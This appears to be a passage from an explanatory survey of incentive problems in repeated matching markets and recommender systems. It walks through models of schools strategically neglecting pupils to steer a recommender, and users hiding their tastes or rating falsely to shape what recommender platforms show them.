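There are several ways to satisfy the inequality. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017), a paper on tracking a quantity that changes at random, lists cases in which a short-sighted policy is optimal, including a discount factor of zero and periods that are independent of each other. In a matching market, these correspond to schools that place no value on future matches and a system in which each period's matches don't depend on earlier periods.

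A system with no memory is interaction-proof for every school, whatever its costs or patience. But a school's past conduct must also not affect later matches through published averages or neighbours' stories, and the recommender cannot use recent data, which makes it less useful to families. A recommender that everyone ignores has the same effect on schools, as Ionescu and colleagues prove for their two-school model.

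Participants who will not return, such as students, have no later matches to improve. A designer can do little to make this true of schools, because a city needs them to stay open. Even if a school has a known closing date, only its final year is safe, because a bad result the year before can still change its last intake. Turnover among head teachers may matter more, since one who plans to leave next summer may not care who enrols after that.

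The designer also can't control how patient a school is, but β does not have to be zero to stop the school from gaining by neglect. In the example with support staff, the school gains from neglect at β = 0.8 but not at 0.75 or below. This is of limited use, because a district can't observe how patient its schools are, and a new head may be more patient than the last.

Schools may also be indifferent among their future matches if every pupil is worth the same to them. Ionescu and colleagues prove a version of this for markets where all students are alike. Real pupils differ, but Ionescu and colleagues suggest in their supplement that a government could move money to schools that take the less wanted ones. In the example, a payment of 35 for each costly pupil would make the school indifferent. The inequality implies that any payment above 5 is enough to deter neglect, because the school no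 longer benefits from neglect once the gap in value between the two kinds of pupil is below 30. The school has to receive the payment regardless of how it treats the pupil, and the district has to know roughly what the pupil costs, which schools have a reason to exaggerate.

Finally, good conduct may also benefit a school in later years. If a school has empty places and profits from every pupil, a bad result that drives pupils away costs it money next year as well as this year. The right side of the inequality is then negative, so truthful conduct beats neglect at any β. This works even if the software uses past results and schools care about the future, but only if schools want the pupils they might otherwise neglect.

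It can also lead a school to do more than truthful interaction requires. The thrifty school from earlier gets 75 if it prepares a pupil and 80 if it doesn't, so truthful interaction means not preparing her, and she scores 80. If a good result would bring the school more than 6.25 extra next year, it will give up the 5 now and prepare her, and she will score 100. This is strategic interaction by definition, so the system is not interaction-proof, but a district might well prefer it to one that is.

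## A two-school model in which truthful conduct does not pay

In the earlier example of easy and hard pupils, the school lost more by neglecting a pupil than it gained, but it could only prepare a pupil fully or not at all. Ionescu and colleagues analyse a model in which a school can also neglect a student slightly. The school loses very little by doing so, and slight neglect drives away the next student of that kind just as well as severe neglect.

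### The set-up

Schools A and B have one place each. Every round brings one cheap student and one expensive student, neither of whom returns. A school chooses an outcome o between 0 and 1 for its student. A cheap student costs nothing to teach, so she is worth o to the school. An expensive student costs 3o/4 to teach, so she is worth o/4. With either student, a school does best in the current round by choosing an outcome of 1, which earns a truthful school 1 from a cheap student and 0.25 from an expensive one.

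A school that attacks at level l still gives cheap students 1 but expensive students only 1 − l. At l = 0.1, an expensive student gets 0.9 and the school earns 0.225 from her instead of 0.25. Attack levels come in steps of 1/L, for some large whole number L, because real schools can't control results with unlimited precision.

Before any advice, a student is equally likely to prefer either school. The recommender looks up how the last student of her type did at each school. It recommends the school with the better result with probability α, called accuracy, and otherwise recommends the other school. The student adopts the recommendation with probability θ, called trust, and otherwise keeps her own ranking. Random serial dictatorship then picks one of the two students to choose first, and the other takes the remaining place.

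Suppose that accuracy and trust are both 1 and that A has the worse record with expensive students. If the expensive student chooses first, she goes to B. If the cheap student chooses first, she picks each school with probability ½, because both have treated cheap students well. If she picks B, the expensive student goes to A. A therefore gets the expensive student with probability ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼, compared with ½ if the two records were equal.

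### What an attack costs and what it earns

Take β = 0.9 and l = 0.1, and suppose that A neglects one expensive student and treats all later ones properly while B is always truthful. A loses 0.025 now. From the next round, its bad record lowers its chance of an expensive student by ¼. A cheap student is worth 0.75 more, so the bad record brings in an extra 0.1875 a round. It lasts until A next gets an expensive student and treats her properly, which happens with probability ¼ in each round. If D is the value of starting the next round with the bad record, then

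D = 0.1875 + 0.9 × ¾ × D

which gives D ≈ 0.58, or about 0.52 today. The school gets back about twenty times what it gave up.

For other values of l and β, the loss is l/4 and the discounted gain is 3β/(16 − 12β). The attack pays when the gain is larger than the loss, which works out to

β > 4l / (3(1 + l))

The loss depends on l, but the gain does not, because the recommender only compares the two records. A result of 0.99 at A loses to a 1 at B, just as a result of 0 does. The school therefore does best with the smallest attack it can manage.

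Ionescu and colleagues get the same threshold by comparing a school that attacks every expensive student with one that never attacks. The two calculations agree because a school that gains from one attack is in the same position when the next expensive student arrives, and gains again. Attacking permanently at l = 0.1 brings a later gain of about 1.63 instead of 0.52. The table gives the figures for permanent attacks at β = 0.9 and the discount factor above which attacking at each level yields a net gain.

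| Attack level | Loss now | Later gain, discounted | Pays if β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.010 | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.41 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.13 | 0.67 |

The theorem in the paper states that schools have an incentive to attack when β is above 2/3. Above this threshold, a school gains from a full attack and from every smaller one. Schools can also gain from smaller attacks when β is below 2/3. For example, a school that gave next year only a tenth of the weight of this year would still gain from an attack at level 0.04.

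### Weaker recommendations

Perfect accuracy and trust are unrealistic, so Ionescu and colleagues also let both vary. Their effect on the match depends on a single number,

k = θ(2α − 1)/2

which is ½ when accuracy and trust are perfect, and 0 when students ignore the recommendations or when the recommendations are no better than a coin toss. A school with the worse record gets the expensive student with probability (1 − k)/2. The paper does not give a general threshold, but its lemmas imply that an attack pays when

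β > 2l / (l + k(3 + l))

With k = ½ this is the formula from before. Now suppose that half of students follow the recommendation and that it matches the records six times in ten, so k is only 0.05. An attack at level 0.25 can't pay, since it would need a β above 1.2. An attack at level 0.1 needs a β above 0.78. But an attack at level 0.01 needs only 0.125. Solving for l instead shows that an attack pays whenever

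l < 3kβ / (2 − β − kβ)

The right side is positive whenever k and β are. So if students put any trust in recommendations that are even slightly better than random, and schools care about the future at all, some attack is small enough to be worthwhile.

Ionescu and colleagues prove that a school's gain from attacking rises continuously with both accuracy and trust. They also prove that when trust is zero or accuracy is 50 per cent, truthful conduct is a school's best choice whatever the other school does, which is the stronger of the definition's two possible guarantees. They infer that, for any given level of trust, truthful conduct stays optimal up to some maximum accuracy.

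This is correct, but the range can be tiny. If attack levels come in steps of 0.01, β is 0.9 and students trust the recommender fully, truthful conduct is safe only up to an accuracy of about 50.4 per cent. Finer steps push the limit closer to 50 per cent. A designer could not use this range, because a recommender that unreliable would be almost worthless to students.

### How the schools drive each other down

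If A attacks at level 0.1, the recommender sends expensive students to B. B can reverse this by attacking at 0.11, if that is the next available level. Ionescu and colleagues prove that when β is above 4/5, the best reply to an attack is always to attack one level higher. Attacking several levels higher would cost B more without moving any more students.

They suggest that the damage would be small at first, since neither school has a reason to jump straight to severe neglect. But A can now gain by going one step further than B, then B by going one step further than A, and so on until both schools give expensive students an outcome of 0. The records are then equal again, and each school gets the expensive student half the time, as at the start. Each school now averages 0.5 a round, or 0.5/(1 − β) in total, compared with 0.625/(1 − β) when both are truthful. At β = 0.9 the totals are 5 and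 6.25.

This is a Nash equilibrium. If A started to treat expensive students properly while B went on neglecting them, A would get them three quarters of the time. It would earn 0.25 more from its current student, but its average in later rounds would fall from 0.5 to 0.4375. Above β = 4/5, the later losses outweigh the immediate gain. However, both schools would be better off if they reformed together, and expensive students would go from 0 to 1.

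### Markets where truthful conduct survives

The argument depends on schools wanting one kind of student more than another. Suppose both students in each round are expensive. Each school will get one of them whatever its record, so neglect costs it money now and changes nothing later. The same is true if every student causes the school the same net loss, as long as there are at least two students, because each school would prefer to have none but can't avoid getting one.

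If only one student arrives each round and she has some value to a school, an attack hurts the attacker, because all later students will prefer the other school and the attacker will never get another student. Ionescu and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for both schools to be truthful in all of these markets.

The result reverses when each round has a single student whom neither school wants. Suppose a school loses 1 if it treats her as well as possible and 1.025 if it attacks at level 0.1. A truthful school expects to receive such a student every other round, so at β = 0.9 its expected discounted loss from the next round on is 4.5. By attacking now, it loses an extra 0.025 but can send every later student to its truthful rival. This leaves it better off for any β above about 0.05. Ionescu and colleagues have refugee placement in mind, since a town may regard every arrival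 as a burden.

### The simulation

The theorems cover one matching mechanism and four possible matches between schools and students. Ionescu and colleagues simulated markets with two or ten schools, and 20 students per school, to see whether the incentive persists in larger markets. Each run covered 100 simulated years, and they used 20 random seeds.

Students enter with a level of knowledge from 0 to 5, and every school can bring any student up to 5. A school earns the student's final level minus a cost for each level of improvement. A truthful school brings everyone up to 5. An attacking school brings only the students who need little help up to 5, roughly the easier half of those the schools compete for. It leaves the others short by a percentage of the top score, so a 4 per cent attack brings them to 4.8. The recommender works as described earlier, using results from the past three years.

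The team compared four mechanisms. Three of them (random serial dictatorship, the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance) use lotteries to decide which students get priority. The fourth, serial dictatorship in order of entry level, lets the strongest student choose first. For each mechanism, one school switched from truthful conduct to attacking while the others stayed truthful.

Attacking usually raised the attacker's utility under the lotteries, but not when students chose in order of entry level. With as many places as students, the attacker gained most under deferred acceptance, where its utility rose by just over 50 per cent. With four students for every place, it gained most under the Boston mechanism, where its utility more than doubled. Gains were larger when students' entry levels were lower and more varied.

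These gains are large partly because of the default costs. One level of improvement is worth 1 to a school and costs it 0.95, so a student who enters at 0 earns the school 0.25 and one who enters at 5 earns it 5. The best students are worth twenty times as much as the worst, compared with four times in the two-school model. Neglect also reduces the school's payoff very little, since a 4 per cent attack takes 0.2 off a student's result but only 0.01 off the payoff.

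Under these defaults, an attacker is clearly ahead by its third year. The team also tried a neglect cost of 0.5 per level, ten times the default, which makes weak students less unattractive. A 25 per cent attack then brought no significant gain until the fifth year. A full attack brought none until the forty-fifth, and before that it left the school significantly behind for up to 16 years. Few head teachers would wait that long, so the size and speed of the gains reflect the assumed costs more than they reflect real schools.

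With four places for every student, attacking benefited a school only when students were a net burden to schools. An attacker could then neglect everyone, fall to the bottom of most students' lists and end up with hardly any students. When students were worth having, the attacking school wanted every student it could get, so its rule gave it nobody to neglect and it behaved exactly like a truthful school. The simulation was therefore bound to find no difference between the two strategies.

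As in the theorems, schools gained more from attacking when forecasts were less noisy and students relied on them more. When noise was 30 per cent and students gave the forecast only half the weight, attacking brought no significant gain under any mechanism. Noise of that size can move a forecast by up to 1.5 points in either direction, which easily hides the 0.2 points that a default attack takes off. A larger attack would be harder to hide, so this does not show that a noisy recommender is safe.

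The escalation also appeared in a simulated market where two schools took turns choosing the best of five attack levels. School A moved to 25 per cent, school B answered with 50, and they continued until both reached 100. Both schools ended worse off than they started. The average student's result fell by 43.2 per cent, and students who had entered at level 0 bore the whole loss.

That figure depends heavily on the mix of students. Truthful schools bring every student to 5, while neglected students stay at 0 under a full attack, so the percentage fall in the average equals the percentage of students neglected, which was about 43% in this population. Students who enter at 3 can lose at most 2 of their 5 points, so the same conduct would lower the average less with a stronger intake.

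### Would it help to let schools choose?

Schools stopped gaining from attacks when students chose in order of entry level, which is also how the schools would rank them. Ionescu and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider letting schools express their preferences freely. A school that can openly reject expensive students has less need to frighten them away.

The result has a simpler explanation. If a school puts off a student who would have taken one of its places, she takes a place elsewhere, and the student she displaces has to move on in turn. When the strongest students choose first, anyone who ends up in the empty place chose later than she did and is therefore weaker and more expensive, so the school has replaced her with someone it wants less. This argument relies on all schools wanting the same students, so it does not show that attacks would stop benefiting schools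 if they wanted different ones.

Bailey (2026), in *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, proves that participants can gain by "tanking", which means making oneself less attractive to chosen partners while reporting one's own preferences honestly. In Gale and Shapley's example of two colleges and two applicants, each applicant prefers the college that prefers the other applicant. When applicants propose under deferred acceptance, each gets her first choice, and both colleges get the applicant they like less. College A can't change this by reordering its list, because only one applicant applies to it. But if A makes a bad enough impression on that applicant, she applies to B instead. B prefers her and rejects the other applicant, who then goes to A, the college that prefers her.

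Bailey shows that some school can gain in this way if and only if a market has more than one stable matching. When all schools rank students identically, there is only one stable matching, which fits the simulation. His proofs are for markets in which each school takes one student, but he shows that larger schools can also gain by tanking.

The schools in his model also know everyone's preferences and lose nothing by looking worse. A school that first had to neglect a real student would need to weigh the better match against what it loses through that neglect. His theorem therefore shows that a school can get a better match by looking worse, but not that the improvement outweighs the loss.

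The two models also differ in who loses when a school gains. In the two-school model with a lottery, every expensive student that A avoids ends up at B, so B loses what A gains. Bailey proves that under deferred acceptance with honest school preferences, a school that gains by tanking never leaves another school worse off. In his example, each college gets its favourite applicant and each applicant gets their second choice. Letting schools express their preferences could therefore stop them from harming each other without protecting the students.

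Hatfield, Kojima and Narita (2016) had already found the underlying problem in *Improving schools through school choice*. No stable mechanism guarantees that a school is never worse off when students come to like it more, and neither does any mechanism that is efficient for students, including the Boston mechanism. A school can therefore gain by becoming less popular. The working-paper version, *Promoting School Competition Through School Choice*, finds that any stable mechanism comes close to giving the guarantee in large districts.

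The large gains under deferred acceptance in the simulation are consistent with this, because a lottery set the priorities there and the matching was stable with respect to the lottery rather than the schools' preferences. In a big city, using schools' real preferences may therefore come close to removing the incentive, at least while students propose. But it would also let schools reject expensive students directly, which public lotteries and priority rules are meant to prevent.

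### Retaliation

Both the theorems and the simulation leave out retaliation, an obvious deterrent. In the proofs, each school chooses one attack level and keeps to it, so A never has to consider whether its attack will provoke B. Even in the escalation, each school picks its best reply as if the other would not respond. This assumption is odd because the schools are supposed to care a lot about the future.

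Suppose that A attacks at level 0.01 and B doesn't change its behavior for a few years, after which both schools fall permanently into full neglect. A gains almost 0.19 a year while its lead lasts, then loses 0.125 a year compared with lasting truthfulness. At β = 0.9, A benefits overall from the attack only if the lead lasts at least five years. Schools that expected a quick collapse would therefore have a reason not to attack, and patience, which encourages attacks in the two-school model, would make them more careful.

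*Stability in Repeated Matching Markets* (Liu 2020) gives a worked example of this kind of deterrence. Hospitals return to the market every year, but each group of trainee doctors comes only once. A clearing house wants to send a good trainee to a rural hospital, although a city hospital could lure her away. The city hospital earns 6 a year under this plan. If it breaks the plan, it can earn at most 9 that year, but the clearing house then switches permanently to an arrangement that gives it 5 a year. The hospital sticks to the plan if its discount factor is above ¾. Japan's clearing house for trainee doctors similarly excludes hospitals that hire against its recommendation.

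Threats cannot discipline a hospital that every trainee prefers, because it can have its favourites every year whatever it did before. Liu calls such hospitals untouchable and shows that they make up a vanishingly small share of large markets. A school like this would also have no reason to neglect anyone strategically, as long as its favourite students kept choosing it whatever its record. The worry is about ordinary schools, which retaliation could discipline.

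However, the clearing house in Liu's example can see who hired whom, whereas a school that neglects a student leaves only a slightly low score, which could equally be due to illness or a weak year. This is partly why Ionescu and colleagues leave out retaliation. They also wanted to avoid the much heavier mathematics of games in which the situation changes from round to round. Small attacks are the most profitable, and their defence is most convincing for these, because a rival could hardly time its retaliation for a drop from 1 to 0.99.

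Ionescu and colleagues call staying undetected a decisive factor but leave it for later work. They note that good auditing might rule out some attacks. An inspector who could recognise only severe neglect might stop the escalation before it reached the bottom, but would not prevent it from starting.

### What if a small gap made only a small difference?

The most fragile part of the model is how it treats small differences. When both schools are truthful, their records are exactly equal, so the slightest dip in one school's record breaks the tie and sends every trusting expensive student to the other school. The simulation has nearly the same feature, because all truthful schools bring all students to 5 and the default forecast noise is only 0.01 per cent.

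Real schools' results differ for many reasons, so losing a fraction of a point would rarely change which school ranks first. Averaging over several past students would shrink the dip, but any dip is enough to break a tie, so the recommender's reliance on a single past student is not the main problem.

Suppose instead that an expensive student's reaction depends on the size of the gap. If A's record is worse by l, she follows the recommendation with probability l and otherwise chooses at random. In the general formula, k is then l/2, and the attack pays when

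β > 4 / (5 + l)

A full attack still requires a β above 2/3, since students react to it as strongly as before. A tiny attack now requires a β of about 0.8, whereas previously a β near zero was enough. At β = 0.9, a permanent attack at level 0.1 brings a net gain of only 0.04, down from 1.61, while a full attack still brings 0.875.

Impatient schools would then leave expensive students alone. Small attacks would no longer be the most worthwhile, so the model would predict that a patient school goes straight to full neglect instead of increasing its neglect one step at a time. Full neglect is also what rivals and inspectors are most likely to notice.

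## Users who steer their own recommendations

Someone who opens a film app every evening is a returning agent too. The app learns from her clicks, so she may skip a film she would enjoy in order to get better suggestions later. Unlike a school, she has no rival, and she is the one who misses out when she skips the film. The app may even serve her better because she skipped it.

### A platform that commits first

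The 2023 model by Cen and colleagues has one user and one platform. The platform moves first by committing to a set of user models and an algorithm. Each user model gives the probability that a certain kind of user would click on each item. The algorithm turns the platform's current view of the user into recommendations. The user knows all this and decides how she will respond to each possible recommendation. She could also be an employer choosing which suggested candidates to interview, or an Uber driver choosing which rides to accept.

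The platform starts by giving every user model some weight. After each response, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight = (old weight × probability of her response under the model) ÷ (the sum of these products over all models)

A model gains weight when it makes the user's responses likely. If she does something impossible under a model, that model's weight drops to zero and stays there.

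A naive user interacts truthfully, while a strategic user works out where the weights will settle under each way of responding and picks the one with the highest average payoff after that. If the weights could settle in several places, she plans for the worst of them. Cen and colleagues also subtract from her payoff the effort of acting differently from how she naturally would.

### Hiding a taste for comedy

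The paper's main example is an app that recommends horror films and comedies. Suppose it has ten of each, and the user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. Clicking on a film is worth 1 to her if she likes it and -1 if she doesn't, and ignoring a film is worth 0. The platform gets 1 from every click.

The platform has three user models. A horror fan clicks on 80 per cent of horror films and never on a comedy, a comedy fan does the reverse, and a general viewer clicks on 80 per cent of everything. The algorithm recommends films in proportion to how likely the user is to click on them, and adds a few at random to keep exploring.

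If she clicks honestly, she will eventually click on a comedy, which a horror fan never does, and on a horror film, which a comedy fan never does. The platform therefore treats her as a general viewer and recommends all 20 films equally often. She likes ten of them, so she gets an average of 0.5 per recommendation.

Now suppose she ignores every comedy, including the two she likes. Her horror clicks are equally likely for a horror fan and a general viewer. But a horror fan always ignores comedies, while a general viewer ignores only 20 per cent of them, so each ignored comedy multiplies the odds that she is a horror fan by five. After ten, the odds have risen almost ten-million-fold. Her feed becomes nearly all horror, and she gets about 0.8 per recommendation, leaving aside exploration and effort.

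Each time she skips a comedy she likes, she gives up 1 now for at most an extra 0.3 per recommendation later. If she discounted the future, she would need a discount factor β above about 0.77 for skipping to be worthwhile, even if a single skip convinced the platform. That threshold is easy to meet when the next recommendation is only minutes away.

The trick works because her tastes don't fit the platform's categories. If she liked only horror films, honest clicks would already give her a horror feed. If she liked half of each kind, she would get 0.5 from any feed, so hiding one taste would gain her nothing.

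### What the platform gains and loses

Her trick also raises the platform's clicks from 0.5 to 0.8 per recommendation. Cen and colleagues prove that this platform never gets fewer clicks from a strategic user than from a naive one, as long as it keeps its algorithm and user models fixed. Both sides benefit because the platform wants clicks and she clicks most when she gets films she likes. On other platforms, the effect of strategic users depends on how far their interests overlap with the platform's. The result also assumes that users understand the algorithm. Someone who misunderstands it could skip films she likes without getting better recommendations.

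Problems arise when the platform uses her data for something else. Her record contains no clicks on comedies, so if the platform opened a comedy channel, it would expect no clicks from her. In fact, she would click on two films in ten.

A change to the algorithm can mislead the platform even more. Suppose the platform almost stops recommending films it classes as toxic, which are the eight horror films she likes and the eight comedies she dislikes. That leaves two horror films she dislikes and two comedies she likes. She would switch to clicking only on comedies, and her feed would soon consist almost entirely of the two she likes. Clicks would rise from 0.8 to nearly 1 per recommendation. The platform would expect no change, because it would predict from her record that she will keep clicking on about 80 per cent of the horror films she sees. In the paper's version, she likes three quarters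 of the horror films and half of the comedies, and the platform expects to lose clicks from a change that would increase them.

Cen and colleagues prove that even if the user models can describe almost any behaviour, a tiny change to the algorithm can throw off the prediction for some user by nearly the largest possible amount. This can happen when two strategies are almost equally good for her, because a small change then makes her switch between them and all her clicks change at once. This is a worst case, since they chose the user's tastes to produce it. With naive users, the error shrinks towards zero as the user models become finer.

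Adding user models can also make matters worse. Suppose a user likes five of the ten horror films and one comedy, and the platform's models of a horror fan and a general viewer both click on 99 per cent of the films that interest them. She hides her taste for the comedy, gets a horror feed and earns 0.5 per recommendation, compared with 0.3 if she clicked honestly. The platform then adds a model of a casual viewer, who clicks on half of everything.

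When she sees two horror films and two comedies, she typically clicks on one horror film and ignores the rest. The probability of this is about 0.01 for a horror fan and 0.06 for a casual viewer, so the platform now treats her as a casual viewer and gives her a mixed feed. To pass as a horror fan, she would have to click on most of the horror films she dislikes, and she would lose more than she gained. She goes back to clicking honestly. Although the new model fits her clicks better, it gives her a worse feed, and both she and the platform drop from 0.5 to 0.3.

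### Trustworthy platforms

Since naive users provide more reliable data, Cen and colleagues suggest that platforms should give people no reason to be strategic. They call a platform κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. In the long run, she gets no more by being strategic than by being naive.
2. In the long run, she gets at least κ by being naive.

The film app fails the first condition because this user gets 0.8 by being strategic and 0.5 by being naive. The same app could pass for someone who likes only horror films, so a platform can be trustworthy for one user and not for another.

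The second condition rules out platforms so useless that nobody needs to game them. A feed of videos that everyone dislikes meets the first condition but fails the second for any κ above 0. A platform with a low κ may also lose users to a rival that offers more.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons why people act strategically. The first is that none of the platform's models fits how the user would naturally behave, as in the film example. The second is that what she wants changes in ways the platform can't observe. For example, someone who usually buys everyday clothes may need an outfit for a wedding, and the shop may then keep recommending formal wear.

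The third reason is that the algorithm uses its information poorly. Suppose the film platform added a model that fitted her exactly, with an 80 per cent chance of clicking on a horror film and a 20 per cent chance of clicking on a comedy. Because the algorithm recommends films in proportion to these chances, one recommendation in five would be a comedy. She would get 0.68 by clicking honestly, but could still get 0.8 by hiding her taste for comedy. If the platform instead learned her taste film by film and recommended only the ten she liked, she would get 1 by clicking honestly and have no reason to hide anything.

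One remedy is to offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. A user whose mood changes can switch feeds instead of skipping things she likes, and she can ignore an algorithm that doesn't suit her. The other remedy is to let users give direct feedback. If a user can easily report that her recommendations are wrong, the platform learns that its models don't fit her and may find out how to improve them.

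Feedback helps only if it takes little effort and the platform acts on it. Users can still steer their feeds through feedback, but they give up less than they would by skipping films. Cen and colleagues prefer feedback to tracking behaviour without users' knowledge. If Facebook stopped relying on likes and tracked how long people looked at each post, users would eventually find out and change how they scroll.

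### Why a minority may avoid the mainstream

The film example has only one user. On most apps, what the platform can infer from a click also depends on who else clicks on the same things. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this as a signalling game, in which users know their own tastes and the platform has to infer them from what users do.

The platform first commits to a rule that turns a user's clicks into a feed. New users then go through a trial period, known as a cold start, in which they see a mix of every kind of content and decide how often to click on each. Chance also affects how many clicks each user makes, so the record is a noisy guide to her tastes. The platform then applies its rule to that record, and she gets the resulting feed from then on. The platform wants exactly what its users want, but it assumes their clicks reflect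 their tastes.

In the paper's main example, a majority likes majority content and most mainstream content, while a minority likes most mainstream content and most niche content. Let "most" mean nine items in ten, let the minority be 45 per cent of users, and let the later feed count twice as much as the trial. (The paper's own formula makes the minority more than half of all users, apparently because of a sign error.)

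The platform gives the niche feed to users who have clicked on any niche content, and the majority feed to those who have clicked only on other content. Users who have clicked on nothing get the niche feed, because minority users click less.

During the short trial, a minority user who clicks on everything she likes will make, on average, 0.3 mainstream clicks and 0.3 niche clicks. The mainstream clicks are worth 0.3 to her. But she has a 19 per cent chance of clicking on something mainstream and nothing niche, and so getting the majority feed, which she doesn't like at all. The niche feed is worth 1.8 to her, so this risk reduces her expected value by about 0.35. She therefore does better to ignore mainstream content, although she likes it as much as niche content.

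Haupt and colleagues conclude that minority users will also click on niche items they don't like, to look more typical of their group. That does not follow from this rule, since a user who ignores all non-niche items gets the niche feed whether or not she clicks on niche ones.

The avoidance can sustain itself. Because minority users never click on mainstream content, the platform infers that they dislike it and never recommends it to them. If they all clicked honestly, the platform would learn that everyone likes mainstream content and could recommend it whenever it was unsure about a user. With these numbers, each minority user would get 2.4 in total, up from 2.1. Majority users would also gain, because about half of them click on nothing during the trial and currently get the niche feed. Nobody would then have a reason to hide their preferences. But no user can bring this about alone,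 because one person's clicks hardly affect what the platform infers about her group.

In one of the three interventions Haupt and colleagues propose, the platform acts as if the minority were larger than it is, for example by duplicating its members' records in the training data. Minority users can then get the niche feed more easily, so they have less need to avoid mainstream content, but more majority users may get the wrong feed.

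The platform could also commit to ignoring clicks on mainstream content. Minority users could then enjoy that content without putting their later feed at risk. But the platform would have less information about its users, and someone who has clicked only on mainstream content may now get the majority feed. Haupt and colleagues offer a general proof that the ability to make such commitments can't lower welfare, but it relies on the assumption, sometimes false, that removing a player's options never creates new equilibria.

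Finally, the platform could change what it shows during the trial. Ideally, it would show items that people enjoy and that reveal which group they belong to. These aims conflict in the example, because everyone likes mainstream content but clicks on it reveal little about a user's group.

### When honest ratings fail a minority

Minority users can also do badly when everyone is honest. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* studies platforms that predict each person's tastes partly from other people's ratings. The paper represents the ratings as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The platform keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, because learning the weaker ones would take too much data or computing. A pattern's strength is its singular value. If n users all rate the same book 1 and rate nothing else, the singular value of their pattern is √n.

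Suppose that 100 mainstream readers give a popular novel a rating of 1, and nine niche readers give a book of poems the same rating. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 3. If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 4.5, it learns nothing about the niche readers and recommends the popular novel to them by default. The paper proves that whenever users rate honestly and the cut-off lies between the two groups' strengths, every majority user gets a favourite item and every minority user gets one she has no interest in.

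Now suppose 50 of the mainstream readers also rate the poems 0.9, although they don't like them. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to 4.8, so the platform keeps it and recommends the poems to the niche readers. The mainstream readers still get the novel, because they rated it higher.

More volunteers would not necessarily help. If all 100 mainstream readers joined in, the ratings would look like a single shared taste for both books. The second pattern's strength would fall to 2.2, lower than when nobody helped, and the niche readers would get the novel again. The paper includes a procedure for finding an effective false rating, but users would need good estimates of other people's tastes and of the platform's cut-off.

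The platform benefits if it cares about accurate recommendations, since the niche readers now get a book they like. It also benefits if it cares about total engagement, because the false ratings count as engagement. The paper therefore argues that a platform may not want to remove the incentive to rate falsely. The engagement benefit is a weaker reason for anyone else to want that incentive kept, because the extra engagement comes from people pretending to like a book.

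The paper also tests the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books. It trains a language model on the records of about 85,000 users to pick two books out of four for each reader. On a separate set of about 21,000 readers, the model got at least one book right 98.8 per cent of the time. But when the alternatives came from popular authors, it often missed niche authors. It recommended Allan Stratton's book to only two of the 21 test readers who had put it on their lists.

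The paper simulates a campaign in which 80 per cent of the readers of the most popular books each add a book by one of ten neglected authors, plus an older book by one of the ten. After retraining, the model recommended Stratton's book to all 21 readers. The success rate for each of the ten authors rose from between 7 and 58 per cent to at least 90 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2 per cent. The gains are large, but each author had only 10 to 26 test readers, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of a site's mainstream readers.

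### Users who find it hard to resist

A user's clicks may also mislead a platform because she gives in to things she would rather avoid. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, distinguishes a user's deliberate decision to start something from how long she then continues, which depends on impulse. The platform's objective is to keep her engaged for as long as possible.

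In one of the paper's examples, a user wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She listens for longer when she plays the singer, so the platform prefers to recommend the singer. Suppose a session of calm music is worth 1 to her and a session of the singer is worth 0.9. If she is truthful and has to choose between the singer and nothing, she plays the singer every time, and the platform never learns that she would rather have something else.

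In this model, users first choose how they will respond to recommendations, and the platform then chooses its best reply. If enough users want calm music, a user who prefers it may have little to do. But if most users' behaviour favours the singer, she has to refuse the singer to show her preference. She then gets nothing this session and calm music from the next session onward. If β is her discount factor per session, playing the singer every time is worth 0.9/(1 − β) in total and refusing once is worth β/(1 − β), so refusing is better only if β is above 0.9.

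Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − β), which is roughly how many sessions ahead the user has to look. In general, she has to look further ahead than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value of a session. Here the answer is ten sessions. If the singer were worth only 0.5, it would be two. Users therefore need the most patience when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when they lose least by giving in.

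A button that lets her register disinterest can shorten the horizon, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music, and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.05. She can then press it and still play the singer slightly less than half the time. Pressing the button shows the platform what kind of user she is, and playing the singer less often makes calm music the better choice for the platform. She gets about 0.4 from the first session instead of nothing, and the horizon falls from ten sessions to six.

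The button makes it easier for users to influence the platform, whereas for schools one would want to make this harder. The model assumes that users know what is good for them and can stick to a decision to refuse, which may be difficult for people who struggle with temptation.

### Is it worth stopping people from gaming a poor model?

The film platform would be interaction-proof if it ignored clicks and recommended all 20 films equally often, but the user would get 0.5 per recommendation instead of 0.8, and the platform would lose just as many clicks. Similarly, if the music platform ignored refusals, the listener could never get it to play calm music.

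These cases differ from school neglect in who is harmed. A school gains from neglecting a pupil while she is harmed, so removing its incentive protects her. The film user gives up only her own enjoyment, and both she and the platform benefit, so removing her incentive without improving the recommendations protects nobody.

A system that people don't need to game still has advantages. A user who doesn't know the trick gets 0.5 from the same app that gives a better-informed user 0.8, much as Boston's old school system favoured parents who knew how to rank schools. Strategic clicks also make the platform's data less reliable. In Haupt and colleagues' example, minority users who hide their tastes keep the whole group from seeing content it likes.

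The best solution is a recommender that serves honest users so well that they gain nothing by gaming it, such as the film platform that learns a user's taste film by film. Until a platform can build one, blocking the ways users compensate for its mistakes may do more harm than good. Cen and colleagues' second condition offers a way to check a platform. If κ is set at 0.8, which is what the film user can already get by gaming the app, the platform that learns her taste passes and the one that ignores her clicks fails.

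## Evidence that people and institutions act on the incentive

The theory assumes that the film user who hides her taste for comedy knows that the app is learning from her, cares what it shows her next and can work out which clicks will help. Cen and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether real listeners do the same.

### An experiment with random songs

The team recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme results, which left 657. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The songs came from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres.

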